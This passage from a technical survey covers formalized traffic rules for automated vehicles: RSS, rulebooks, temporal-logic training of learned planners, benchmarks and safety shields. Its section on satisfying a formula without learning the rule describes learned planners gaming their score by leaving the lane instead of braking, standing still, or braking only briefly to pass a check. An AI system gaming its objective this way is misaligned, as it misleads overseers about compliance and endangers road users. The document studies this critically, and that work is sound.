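R_G1 forbids a gap that is too small, except for a short time after a cut-in, whereas RSS permits such a gap but prescribes how the cars must then behave. Once the distance falls below d_min, the situation is "dangerous" and the rear car must make a "proper response". For ρ seconds it may do anything except accelerate by more than a_acc. After that it must brake by at least b_min until the distance is safe again. If it stops first, it may not set off while the situation is still dangerous. The front car may not brake harder than b_max.

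Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a rear car that responds in this way never hits the car in front:

- The rear car starts driving only when the distance is safe.
- Until the distance becomes unsafe, there can be no collision.
- At the moment when it becomes unsafe, the gap is still just large enough for the rear car to accelerate for ρ seconds and then brake, even if the front car brakes at b_max. The proper response demands nothing harder than this, so the cars do not touch.
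- The response ends with a safe distance or a standstill, and the argument starts again.

Traffic also moves sideways, so RSS defines a safe lateral distance as well. It assumes that both cars steer towards each other during the response time and then stop their sideways motion. A situation is dangerous only if both distances are unsafe, and the cars must correct whichever became unsafe last. Two cars side by side, for example, are already too close along the road, so if they drift towards each other, they must stop drifting. If every car on a road with parallel lanes always responds properly, there are no collisions.

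RSS requires little computation because the ego vehicle can consider one neighbour at a time. Each neighbour yields an upper limit on acceleration, and the lowest limit satisfies them all. This depends on choosing the duties carefully. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached quickly from behind, that duty could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front.

The fifth duty applies when somebody else fails to respond. The ego vehicle must then take evasive action if it can do so without violating its duties towards third parties. For a cut-in, this is stricter than R_G1. However, the evasive manoeuvre only has to work if the other car keeps its current acceleration (or stops, if it is braking), which is a weaker requirement than avoiding every position in a set-based prediction.

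At junctions, RSS is more permissive than the German formulas. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think a car without priority should be able to merge as long as the car with priority can stop in time, because otherwise the car without priority would never be able to merge in dense traffic. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff's intersection rules forbid the ego vehicle from making the other vehicle brake in the area where their paths cross. A plan could therefore satisfy RSS and still break the formalized German rule.

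### Objections and later formalizations

The theorem that nobody crashes assumes that everybody complies. Common sense is a weak basis for that assumption, since other drivers may not share the same common sense.

A second objection is that Mobileye originally stated RSS in equations of motion, not in a logic, so nobody could formally derive the rules' consequences. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes this objection and supplies a version in deontic logic, which has operators for obligation and permission.

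Others had already begun to fill this gap. In 2019 Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues encoded RSS in signal temporal logic so that a program could monitor it. A simplified version of the rear car's duties in a single lane needs two formulas, where a is its acceleration and v its speed:

```
G( ¬safe_distance ⇒ a ≤ a_acc )
G( v > 0 ∧ ¬O[0,ρ] safe_distance ⇒ a ≤ −b_min )
```

The second formula applies once the distance has been unsafe for the whole response time. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) uses formulas of this kind to test an ego vehicle in simulation. It applies them only to the ego vehicle and constrains the other cars as little as possible, which makes the test harder than the conditions the theorem assumes.

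*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) went further and proved the absence of collisions along the road in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. It then compiled the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof. The complaint that RSS has no formal specification is therefore out of date for driving in one lane, but the proof does not cover sideways motion.

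RSS has also entered work on standards. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses the RSS distance to define the critical situations in ISO 34502, an international standard for scenario-based safety evaluation. Another standard, IEEE 2846 (2022), covers the assumptions behind models of safety-related vehicle behaviour, the kind of question RSS leaves to regulators. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) cites a C++ library for the model.

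RSS has only five duties, and none of them mentions a speed limit, a red light or the German duty to keep right, so a vehicle can satisfy all five and still break traffic rules.

### Rulebooks

On some American motorways the limit is 65 mph and most people drive at 80. An automated vehicle can obey the limit or move with the traffic, and either choice may raise the risk of an accident. Rulebooks let developers write down which choice they prefer.

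Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed the idea at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, and described it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). They define a rule as a function that gives every possible course of events a number, which is zero for full compliance and grows with the violation. For a speed limit, the number might be the time spent above it. For a collision with a person, it might be the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a car that cannot avoid the collision still slows down as much as possible. Rules can also cover matters outside the law, such as comfort and the length of the route.

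The rulebook then states which rules outrank which. Two rules may have equal rank, or the developer may leave their order open. Plan x is at least as good as plan y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranking rule less than y does.

Suppose a van has stopped in the ego vehicle's lane and the line to the left is solid. The following table, adapted from an example by Censi and colleagues, uses 1 for a violation and 0 for compliance.

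| Plan | Stuck behind the van | Crosses the line | Too close to the van | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: drive up to the van and stop | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| B: squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | short |
| C: cross the line and pass | 0 | 1 | 0 | long |
| D: cross the line in a wider arc | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

The rule against getting stuck ranks highest and the rule about length lowest. The developer has not decided whether the solid line matters more than the distance to the van. Plan A loses to all the others, and C beats D because it is shorter. B and C are not comparable, so the planner may choose either. C wins if the developer ranks the distance above the line, and B wins if the line ranks higher.

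When the lane is too narrow for plan B, a planner that must satisfy "always stay within the lane" has to wait until the van leaves, unless the law itself contains an exception. With the rulebook, the ego vehicle crosses the line instead. A rule against collisions would rank above all the others, so the ego vehicle would still wait if an oncoming car made C and D dangerous.

Censi and colleagues prove that developers can refine a rulebook without overturning its existing preferences by ranking rules whose order was left open, merging rules of equal rank (for example, into a weighted sum) or adding a new rule at the bottom. A country could therefore publish a short rulebook and leave the details to manufacturers. The nuTonomy cars used about 15 rules, and the researchers estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups.

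They also claim that a rulebook can fully capture RSS by ranking collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault above collisions that are not. This ranking reproduces the focus on blame in RSS, but the rulebook still needs a definition of fault, which RSS provides through its distances and proper responses.

An experiment by Censi and colleagues shows how such a ranking can change a planner's choice. The planner of a Renault Zoe travelling at 9.5 m/s was given false data showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. With braking limited to 3.5 m/s², a collision was unavoidable. When all collisions counted equally, the planner chose to swerve and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to slow down. When avoiding at-fault collisions ranked higher, it chose to stay in its lane, where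 the impact would be harder. Which choice is right is not a technical question, and Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not decide it. They want national or global regulation to fix the rankings that concern safety and liability.

A single ranking may not suit every situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for planners with several objectives, sorts its rules into groups such as road compliance, precaution and comfort. It presents its ranking of these groups only as a baseline, because the appropriate order depends on the driving context.

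### Planning with the smallest violation

A ranking without ties or gaps allows lexicographic comparison, in which the planner compares two plans by the most important rule and looks at the next rule only if the plans are equal on that one. Halder and colleagues use this in a planner for cases where neither ordinary planning nor trajectory repair finds a plan that satisfies everything.

If violations are compared exactly, a tiny difference on the first rule outweighs a large one on the second, so a plan with violations of 3.005 and 100 beats one with 3.006 and 2. Halder and colleagues therefore sort violations into a few levels, so that exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h can count as the same. They pack the levels into a single binary number, with the most important rule in the leading digits. In their example, the ego vehicle approaches a broken-down vehicle, and the rules, from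 most to least important, are to avoid collisions, make progress and stay in the lane.

| Plan | Collision | Progress | Lane | Binary | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 001 01 | 5 |
| Passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 001 10 | 6 |
| Gets furthest but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 001 11 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane, makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 101 00 | 20 |
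| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 100 00 | 48 |

The plan with the lowest score ranks first. No amount of lane violation can outweigh one level of progress, because lane violations affect only the last two digits of the score. However, using levels can reverse the order of two plans. The third plan makes slightly more progress than the second and would rank above it in an exact comparison, but it ranks below it when progress is measured in levels.

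The first two plans would have the same ordinary robustness because their maximum distances outside the lane are equal. The researchers' measure combines the size of a violation with its duration.

The program searches for a plan with a low score by randomly varying the steering and acceleration, simulating the results and shifting its plan towards the better ones. It repeats this 20 times, with smaller variations each time. The classic method optimizes the rules one at a time, from most to least important, without worsening the result for any earlier rule. On 1,750 CommonRoad scenarios with 12 rules, the new method took 0.38 seconds on average and the classic one 4.9 seconds. The classic method used the same random search and found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. Even 0.38 seconds is slow for a vehicle that replans many times a second.

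A version of R_G1 ranks fifth among the 12 rules. Staying in the lane is sixth, giving way at intersections seventh, and keeping to the schedule last. Under this ranking, the planner would enter an intersection out of turn to avoid leaving its lane, as long as no collision or unsafe distance results. It would also wait behind a broken-down vehicle if it could stop comfortably, the opposite of its behaviour in the smaller example. These choices depend on the ranking, which the method does not show to be right.

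The method tries a finite number of samples, so it does not prove that its plan is the best. It also predicts that every other vehicle will keep its current speed. Halder and colleagues therefore want a human operator or an automated verifier to approve each plan that breaks a rule. Without approval, the vehicle follows a fail-safe trajectory.

### Rules with a tolerance for risk

The outcome of a plan is uncertain when the ego vehicle chooses it. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) therefore gives each rule a risk measure and a threshold. The measure reduces all possible violations of the rule to one number, such as their average or the worst case. Only the amount above the threshold counts, so when plans are safe enough under the higher-ranking rules, the choice between them depends on the lower-ranking ones.

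In Wongpiromsarn's example, the ego vehicle drives at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on a pavement 25 metres ahead. One of them might step into the road, and is more likely to if the vehicle slows and seems to be giving way. Violation of the collision rule is measured as the square of the impact speed.

| Plan | Probability of a collision | Squared impact speed | Other violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the speed | 0.1% | 225 | none |
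| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 | slight delay to traffic |
| Brake to a standstill | 0 | – | delay and discomfort |
| Hold the speed, move 1 m out of the lane | 0 | – | lane keeping |

Slowing down gently has a higher average violation (1.75) than holding the speed (0.225), but a smaller worst-case violation. If the developer accepts a collision probability of 0.1%, holding the speed is the best of the four plans because it breaks no other rule. With a stricter limit, the vehicle brakes to a standstill, or moves over if the lane rule has a tolerance of one metre. A worst-case measure with a threshold of zero is the closest to set-based verification, although the example contains only four scenarios.

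A follow-up, Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, adds an algorithm whose results come with a certificate. It describes the available driving policies by a few adjustable numbers and divides their range into boxes. For each rule, starting with the most important, it does the following:

1. It evaluates the risk at the centre of a box. A known limit on how fast the risk can change then gives bounds for the whole box. If the risk at the centre is 0.5 and can change by at most 0.1 within the box, every policy in it has a risk between 0.4 and 0.6.
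2. It discards boxes that cannot contain the best policy and splits others into smaller ones.
3. When the computing time runs out, it passes the remaining policies on to the next rule, together with a bound on how far they may be from the best achievable value.

Wongpiromsarn proved that these bounds hold however early the computation stops, and tested the algorithm on a simulated motorway merge. The certificate limits how far a policy can be from the best one under the assumed probabilities, so even a policy with a gap of zero may carry a risk of collision if every alternative is worse or the threshold permits it. The bounds also require exact risk values and a correct limit on how fast those values change, which may be hard to obtain when the risk comes from simulations.

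### Keeping collisions out of the ranking

A ranking always gives the vehicle a plan to follow, but without proof that the plan obeys a particular rule. If the planner finds an optimal plan, the only guarantee is that no available plan is strictly better under the ranking.

Several planners therefore rank the traffic rules and treat safety separately. Halder, Christ and Althoff, in *Lexicographic Mixed-Integer Motion Planning with STL Constraints*, combine a rulebook with reachable sets that prevent collisions. *Efficient Hybrid Hard--Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty* (2026) makes the safety conditions binding and lets the planner relax only the traffic rules. The planner computes one trajectory for several hypotheses about the other vehicles, such as a car yielding or proceeding. The safety conditions cover only those hypotheses, so they cover less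 than a set-based prediction would.

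## The case for teaching the rules to a learned planner

Verification, repair and ranking apply the rules while the vehicle is driving. Other researchers use the rules to train a planner, so that it proposes lawful plans that seldom need correction. A trained network is also fast. Meng and Fan (2025), in *Diverse Controllable Diffusion Policy with Signal Temporal Logic*, report that an optimizer took 36 seconds to generate trajectories for a scene under temporal-logic rules, while their network took 0.17 seconds. However, only 44% of the network's trajectories obeyed the rules, compared with 75% of the optimizer's.

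### What imitation teaches

Many learned planners imitate recorded drivers. Training adjusts the planner's parameters θ to minimize the average difference between its output and the driver's:

L_imitation(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ‖a_θ(scene_i) − a_i‖²

Here a_i is what the driver did in scene i, and a_θ(scene_i) is what the planner would do. The formula has no term for the law, so if the driver followed too closely, it penalizes the planner for keeping the legal distance. Violations are common in such data. Most vehicles in the highD recordings broke at least one formalized motorway rule.

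A learned planner can pick up traffic violations from its demonstrator, even when the demonstrator is a computer. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on about 20,000 images from an automated driver in the CARLA simulator. The network chose a suitable speed on icy roads in only 43.6% of cases, which the researchers attribute to demonstrations that broke the speed rule for such roads.

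Recordings also contain few of the situations in which a particular rule matters, and logical rules can supply some of the missing information. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes a perception network that was penalized for outputs that contradicted logical constraints. When only 20% of the data was labeled, the penalty improved detection precision by up to 3.95%.

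### From a formula to a training signal

Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then shifts the parameters to reduce it. Robustness suits this method because, unlike a true-or-false verdict, it responds to small changes.

Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone (2020), in *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, turn any formula in signal temporal logic into a chain of elementary calculations that standard machine-learning software can differentiate. With a learned planner, training then works as follows:

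1. The network produces a plan.
2. The program calculates the margin of each predicate at each time step.
3. It combines the margins with minimum and maximum operations, as the formula prescribes, until a single robustness value ρ remains.
4. It calculates the rule loss max(0, m − ρ), which is zero once the robustness reaches a chosen margin m.
5. It works backwards through these calculations, multiplying their derivatives, to find out how each network parameter affects the loss. This is called backpropagation.

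A developer can add the rule loss to the imitation loss with a weight γ that determines how much the rules count.

For the safe-distance rule R_G1, one of the derivatives in the fifth step measures how the required distance changes with speed. With the braking limit and reaction time from the German motorway study, it is 0.3 + v/10. At 30 m/s, driving 1 m/s more slowly therefore reduces the required distance by about 3.3 metres.

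### Spreading the gradient over time

Suppose a plan has three time steps, and the gap to the car ahead minus the safe distance is 3, −1 and 2 metres. The robustness of "always keep a safe distance" is the minimum of these values, −1. Its gradient is 1 at the second step and 0 at the other two, so training gets no information about those two steps. *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic* (Uzun and Açıkmeşe, 2026) calls this problem locality. It calls a related problem masking, where one part of a formula determines the value and the other parts have no effect on it.

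A common remedy is to replace the minimum and maximum with smooth functions based on the log-sum-exp formula:

- smooth minimum = −(1/k) · ln(Σ e^(−k·a_i))
- smooth maximum = (1/k) · ln(Σ e^(k·a_i))

The a_i are the values to combine, and k is the smoothing constant. A large k gives a result close to the exact one, while a small k spreads the gradient more widely. Another option is a weighted average of the a_i, in which smaller values receive more weight when it replaces a minimum and larger values when it replaces a maximum. For the three margins above, the results are:

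| Measure | k | Value | Gradient at steps 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum | – | −1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Log-sum-exp | 1 | −1.07 | 0.02, 0.94, 0.05 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.2 | −4.46 | 0.22, 0.50, 0.27 |
| Weighted average | 0.2 | +0.72 | 0.12, 0.67, 0.20 |

According to the last row, the plan satisfies the rule, although the vehicle is a metre too close at the second step. With k = 1, the weighted average would be −0.79, which has the correct sign.

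This mistake can't happen with the log-sum-exp minimum, which is never higher than the true minimum. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin, 2020) proves that the gap between the two is at most ln(n)/k for n values. For three values, the bound is 5.5 metres with k = 0.2 and 0.11 metres with k = 10.

The log-sum-exp approximation always overestimates the maximum, which is used to compute the robustness of formulas with "eventually", "or" and "if … then". Suppose another car has cut in, and the ego vehicle must restore a safe distance at one of the next three time steps. Its margins are −3, −2 and −1 metres, so it fails at all three. The exact robustness is −1. The smooth value is −0.59 with k = 1, but +0.36 with k = 0.5, which wrongly indicates compliance.

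Gilpin and colleagues avoid such errors by using log-sum-exp for the minimum and the weighted average for the maximum. Neither approximation can exceed the true value, so a positive result proves that the plan satisfies the formula. In the cut-in example with k = 0.5, their measure gives −1.7. However, it can indicate a violation when the plan complies. Uzun and Açıkmeşe use a newer measure that is smooth and always has the correct sign for the time steps it evaluates. They point out that a plan can still violate an "always" rule between two time steps.

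Developers can also use a smooth measure only for training and judge the finished plans by their exact robustness. The smoothing then affects what the planner learns but not how its plans are judged.

### Rewards for learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a planner tries actions and learns to choose those that earn the highest total reward. The reward does not have to be differentiable, so it can come from a true-or-false check, a robustness value or an automaton.

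An automaton is useful when a rule depends on the past. If the planner receives the automaton's current state as an input, it can account for whether the vehicle has already waited at a stop line. The developer can reward the planner for reaching an accepting state and penalize it for breaking the rule. Such rewards may be rare, which slows learning, whereas robustness gives feedback at every step.

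Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, use robustness to make a conventional planner more far-sighted. The planner plans two seconds ahead, so it may begin to overtake a lorry and detect an upcoming no-overtaking sign too late. They train a network to estimate the future reward from any traffic situation, and the planner uses this estimate to choose among drivable, collision-free trajectories.

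The researchers trained one network for R_G1, which forbids driving faster than traffic to the left, and another for a new rule on no-overtaking signs. They used 100 highD scenarios and inserted the signs by hand. For the sign rule, the learned estimate began to discourage the left lane about 70 metres before the sign, compared with 50 metres for a planner that used only current robustness. The estimates for R_G1 remained unstable. The study shows that the network predicts some violations, but it reports no violation rates that would show how many the network prevents.

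The rule reward also discouraged progress. Near the destination, fewer time steps remained to collect rewards, so the network assigned those situations a lower value. The researchers had to add a separate reward for progress.

### Training with the British Highway Code

Dagda and colleagues then corrected their imitation-trained network with three rules from the British Highway Code, covering speed, following distance, and priority for pedestrians and cyclists. The network is a vision–language–action model, which takes a camera image and text and outputs controls and a written explanation.

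For every training scene, the program samples four candidate actions and predicts the vehicle's motion a short time ahead for each. A candidate scores +1 for each applicable rule it satisfies and −1 for each one it doesn't. The reward is the average of these scores, plus a small bonus for satisfied rules, minus the squared difference from the demonstrator's action. Training then makes candidates with above-average rewards more likely.

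The researchers tested the result on about 3,600 held-out samples. The figures below for individual rules are converted from their compliance scores and cover only samples where that rule applied.

| Check | After imitation | After rule training |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable speed | 96% | 100% |
| Following distance | 87% | 90% |
| Priority for others | 0% | 100% |
| Overall pass rate | 92.9% | 97.6% |

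The priority result is less impressive than it looks, because a vehicle passes this check if it begins to slow down, even if it does not let the pedestrian cross. The same program supplied the training rewards and scored the test, so any mistake in its rules or in how it interprets the images could affect both.

The contribution of each rule is also unclear. Priority violations rose from 0 to 6.1% when the researchers left the priority rule out of the reward, but they also rose to 5.4% when the researchers kept the priority rule and left out the speed rule. The researchers did not continue training any version on the imitation term alone, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the rules.

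When driving straight ahead, the best-performing version selected braking in 38.7% of cases, compared with about 30% for two other versions trained with the same rules. It selected acceleration in 4% of cases, compared with about 10% for the others. The test used recorded images, and the network never drove the simulated car, so the study can't show whether this caution would delay the vehicle or cause it to stop unnecessarily.

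### Guiding a diffusion planner

Rules can also influence a learned planner while it generates a plan. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps until a plausible trajectory remains. Robustness guidance nudges the unfinished trajectory towards higher robustness between these steps. It uses the same gradients as in training but leaves the network's parameters unchanged.

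Meng and Fan combine this with rule-based training. They generate many additional trajectories from scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore, and use an optimizer to adjust them to satisfy rules on speed, distance and lane keeping. They train a diffusion model on these trajectories, add a second network that corrects trajectories that still break a rule, and apply guidance in the last five of 100 denoising steps. They aim to create realistic traffic for simulators, but their method produces motion plans in the same way as a planner.

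They tested it in 26 difficult scenes. At each time step, the program generated 64 trajectories and followed the one with the highest robustness.

| Method | Trajectories that complied | Trials with a collision | Distance driven | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model alone | 16.8% | 3 | 83.5 m | 0.03 s |
| Earlier method with guidance at every step | 70.4% | 3 | 92.2 m | 9.28 s |
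| Meng and Fan, without guidance | 44.8% | 5 | 74.2 m | 0.06 s |
| Meng and Fan, with guidance | 76.3% | 2 | 88.6 m | 0.38 s |

Guidance clearly improved compliance, but 26 trials are too few to show that two collisions are better than three. The rules' limits also came from recorded driving, not traffic law. The researchers set the limits for each recorded scene so that the human driver just satisfied them, and the driving test used the widest range found in the training data. If a recorded driver was speeding, the formula's speed limit rose to match. Meng and Fan list the lack of guarantees among the method's limitations.

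*Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) reports that a diffusion planner trained with several driving rules performed substantially better than one guided only while generating a plan. But the guidance covered only collisions, so the comparison doesn't show whether training or guidance works better with the same set of rules.

### How planners respond to traffic signs

*TrafficSignBench* measures compliance while the planner drives a simulated vehicle and other traffic reacts to it. It has automatic checkers for 34 signs from the Russian traffic code, 91% of which have an equivalent in Germany. The developers placed the signs on road layouts from Moscow and arranged the scenes so that the rule would matter. For example, some scenes prohibit the shorter route to the destination, and in others a convoy with priority sets off just as the ego vehicle approaches. The benchmark has 29 scenario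 types and 5,800 test scenes.

A planner passes a scene only if it obeys the sign and reaches its destination. Five of the eight standard planners are versions of a simple car-following formula, and these had the highest overall scores, up to 9.0%. The other three are learned planners. PPO and CaRL learned by trial and error, and PlanT-2 by imitation.

| Planner | Priority | Speed | Obstacles | Routing | Overall |
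|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3.0% | 17.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| CaRL | 2.0% | 10.2% | 3.7% | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| PlanT-2 | 5.8% | 29.8% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| PlanT-2, fine-tuned | 57.2% | 96.2% | 90.8% | 58.4% | 72.3% |
| CaRL with hand-written sign constraints | 80.6% | 95.2% | 87.9% | 68.5% | 80.0% |

To fine-tune PlanT-2, the developers gave all eight standard planners hand-written constraints, such as hard braking before a stop line. They used a rule checker to remove drives that disobeyed the sign, and kept only those that also reached the destination. They then trained PlanT-2 to imitate the best of these.

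The standard planners score low partly because they have no explicit access to the sign rules. The fine-tuned version receives each sign's type as an input. Without this input, its score on a subset of 580 scenes fell from 72.8% to 15.4%.

The fine-tuned planner violated a sign in 3.4% of the test scenes. In another 24.7%, it obeyed the sign but did not reach its destination. It reached its destination more often than the original PlanT-2 (74.8% versus 56.1%) and collided less often (12.0% versus 43.3%), but its efficiency score was about half as high. Most scenes test one rule at a time, and the planner does not have to recognize signs from camera images.

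### What a violation rate can support

A violation rate measures how often a planner broke the rules in a particular set of scenes. Even a rate of zero doesn't establish that the next plan will be lawful. If a planner passes n independent tests without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. For 3,600 tests, that is one violation in 1,200 plans. A planner that produces ten plans per second could then break a rule every two minutes on average.

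The priority result of Dagda and colleagues supports an even weaker conclusion, because the rule applied in only some of their samples and images from the same drive are not independent.

A planner's compliance rate can also change with the scenes it is tested on. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) compares planners in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, and in dangerous scenes generated by a diffusion model. The planner with the better nuPlan score lost more of its performance in the dangerous scenes. A planner trained on formalized rules could likewise comply in familiar situations but fail in unusual ones.

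### Satisfying a formula without learning the rule

Training rewards whatever raises the score, including unintended behaviour. Conditional rules are especially vulnerable. For example, the robustness of "if the ego vehicle is in the same lane, it keeps a safe distance" is max(−c, d), where c measures how far the vehicle is inside the lane and d is the distance margin, so a planner can raise the score by leaving the lane instead of increasing its distance.

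Suppose the vehicle is half a metre inside the lane and 8 metres too close to the car ahead. The robustness is max(−0.5, −8) = −0.5, and the whole gradient goes to the lane position. Training therefore pushes the vehicle half a metre sideways and does nothing to make it brake. Smoothing the maximum with log-sum-exp and k = 1 hardly helps, because the distance margin still receives less than a thousandth of the gradient. Moving out of the lane may be a sensible response, but other rules have to ensure that the space beside the vehicle is free.

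Standing still is an even simpler way to satisfy many formulas. A parked car never exceeds the speed limit or crosses a stop line without waiting. Huang and colleagues counter this by rewarding progress, and *TrafficSignBench* counts a test as passed only if the vehicle arrives. Uncapped robustness rewards have a similar weakness, since a planner can increase its reward by leaving a much larger gap than the law requires. The margin m in the rule loss removes this incentive.

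Dagda and colleagues give no reward for rules that do not apply. All four candidate actions also share the same description of the scene, so none can earn a better score by making a rule inapplicable. However, a network could still learn to pass their priority check by braking briefly and then driving on.

### Combining training with checking

Developers can train a planner on the rules and still check each plan before the vehicle drives it. The checker would reject any plan with negative exact robustness, however well the planner performed in training. Training would reduce the number of rejections. The fine-tuned PlanT-2 violated a sign in 198 of 5,800 scenes, and a reliable sign checker would have had to intervene in those 198.

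Teaching the rules to a planner and then checking its plans provides less protection if both steps use the same formula. If the planner has learned to exploit a gap in the formula, the checker will approve the resulting plans. For example, a vehicle that brakes only slightly in front of a pedestrian would pass the priority check on the road as it did in training. The checker needs at least one requirement without this gap, such as staying out of every place the pedestrian could reach.

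## The case for a verified layer around a learned planner

The induction proof behind online verification doesn't rely on any property of the planner. Some researchers conclude that the planner can be a black box, as long as a safety layer passes only verified plans to the controls. Developers who use a learned planner still have to decide what the layer does with an unsafe plan and whether the layer is active during training.

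### Shields built from temporal logic

During reinforcement learning, a planner also tries dangerous actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, proposed a "shield", a program that keeps the planner's actions within a temporal-logic formula during training and afterwards. They construct it in advance:

1. They translate the formula into an automaton.
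2. They write a second automaton that describes roughly how the surroundings can react to each action. It may leave out details and probabilities, but it has to include everything that can really happen.
3. They combine the two automata into a game. The surroundings choose what happens next, the planner chooses an action, and the planner loses if it ever violates the formula.
4. They compute all positions from which the planner can avoid losing forever, whatever the surroundings do. The shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to another such position.

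One example is a water tank that must always contain less than 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, and after every switch the valve must keep its setting for three seconds. Opening it at 94 litres could therefore bring the tank to 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, even though the tank is not yet full. A car has to brake well before a cliff for the same reason.

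Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the shield prevents every violation and forbids no more than necessary under the model of the surroundings. The guarantee no longer holds if the real surroundings do something the model excludes.

Even the water tank leads to a game with 602 positions, and traffic has infinitely many. Automated driving researchers therefore compute reachable sets while the vehicle is driving instead of solving a game in advance.

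### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey with its own experiments, distinguish three designs by how they deal with unsafe actions:

```
MASKING
scene → layer lists the safe actions → planner picks one → vehicle

REPLACEMENT
scene → planner picks an action → layer checks it
            safe   → vehicle
            unsafe → layer substitutes a verified action → vehicle

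PROJECTION
scene → planner picks an action → layer checks it
            safe   → vehicle
            unsafe → layer moves it to the nearest safe action → vehicle
```

Suppose the planner controls only the acceleration. The car in front is close, so the layer can verify only values between −6 and −1 m/s², but the planner would otherwise choose 2 m/s². With masking, the planner has to choose a value in the verified range. With replacement, the vehicle might brake at 6 m/s², if that is its fail-safe plan. With projection, it brakes at 1 m/s², because −1 is the verified value closest to 2.

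Masking requires the layer to identify the safe actions before the planner chooses, which is easiest when there are only a few actions, such as "change to the left lane". Replacement needs only one verified alternative, which in Pek and Althoff's verifier is the fail-safe trajectory.

Projection changes a rejected action as little as possible, but it leaves the vehicle at the edge of what is safe. Krasowski and colleagues found that after several unsafe proposals in a row, very few safe actions remained. Small rounding errors could also leave the solver without a solution, so a projection layer needs a fallback too.

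The comparison of the three designs used two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a drone, and five learning algorithms. All three designs prevented every safety violation. Replacing unsafe actions with randomly chosen safe ones earned the highest average reward on the drone task. Neither task involves road users, so the ranking may not apply to traffic.

### Lane changes with set-based prediction

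*High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing* (Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues, 2018) used masking for a planner that learned to change lanes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, 2020) developed this approach further.

The learned planner can change lanes to the left or right, or stay in its lane. For each option, the layer generates trajectories of up to 2.7 seconds and adds full braking at the end. It then checks them against set-based predictions of the other vehicles and masks the options that fail. If no option remains, a verified cruise control keeps the vehicle in its lane at a safe distance.

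The researchers trained two types of neural network on highD scenes, each with and without the layer. In each scene, the planner takes over from a recorded driver and tries to get to where that driver was about 12 seconds later. They then tested all four networks both with and without the layer.

| | Tested without the layer | Tested with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained without the layer** | 0.8–1.3% collided; 95–97% reached the goal | None collided; about 87% reached the goal |
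| **Trained with the layer** | 23–27% collided | None collided; 75–88% reached the goal |

These figures leave out collisions that the ego vehicle did not cause. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths and cannot react, so some hit the ego vehicle from behind.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff later designed a similar layer for lane changes and intersections in cities.

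### How the layer changes what the planner learns

The planners trained with the layer collided so often without it because they had only learned to choose among safe options. They had never experienced a dangerous situation or its penalty, so they had not learned to recognize unsafe options. Such a planner is a poor backup if the layer fails on the road.

Adding the layer only after training worked well in this study. With it, the planners reached the goal less often than they had without it, but as often as the best planner that had trained with it. Training with the layer needed one million steps instead of three million, but each step took 5.46 seconds instead of 0.112, so training took about 16 times as long overall. Adding the layer afterwards is therefore faster for training in a simulator, but a planner that learns on real roads needs the layer from the start.

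Training can also be faster because the planner doesn't have to discover how to avoid danger and can concentrate on its task. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this argument for a shield designed for an opponent's worst possible behaviour. Its tool generates the model of the surroundings automatically, so nobody has to write an automaton by hand, but it does this for simple grid worlds.

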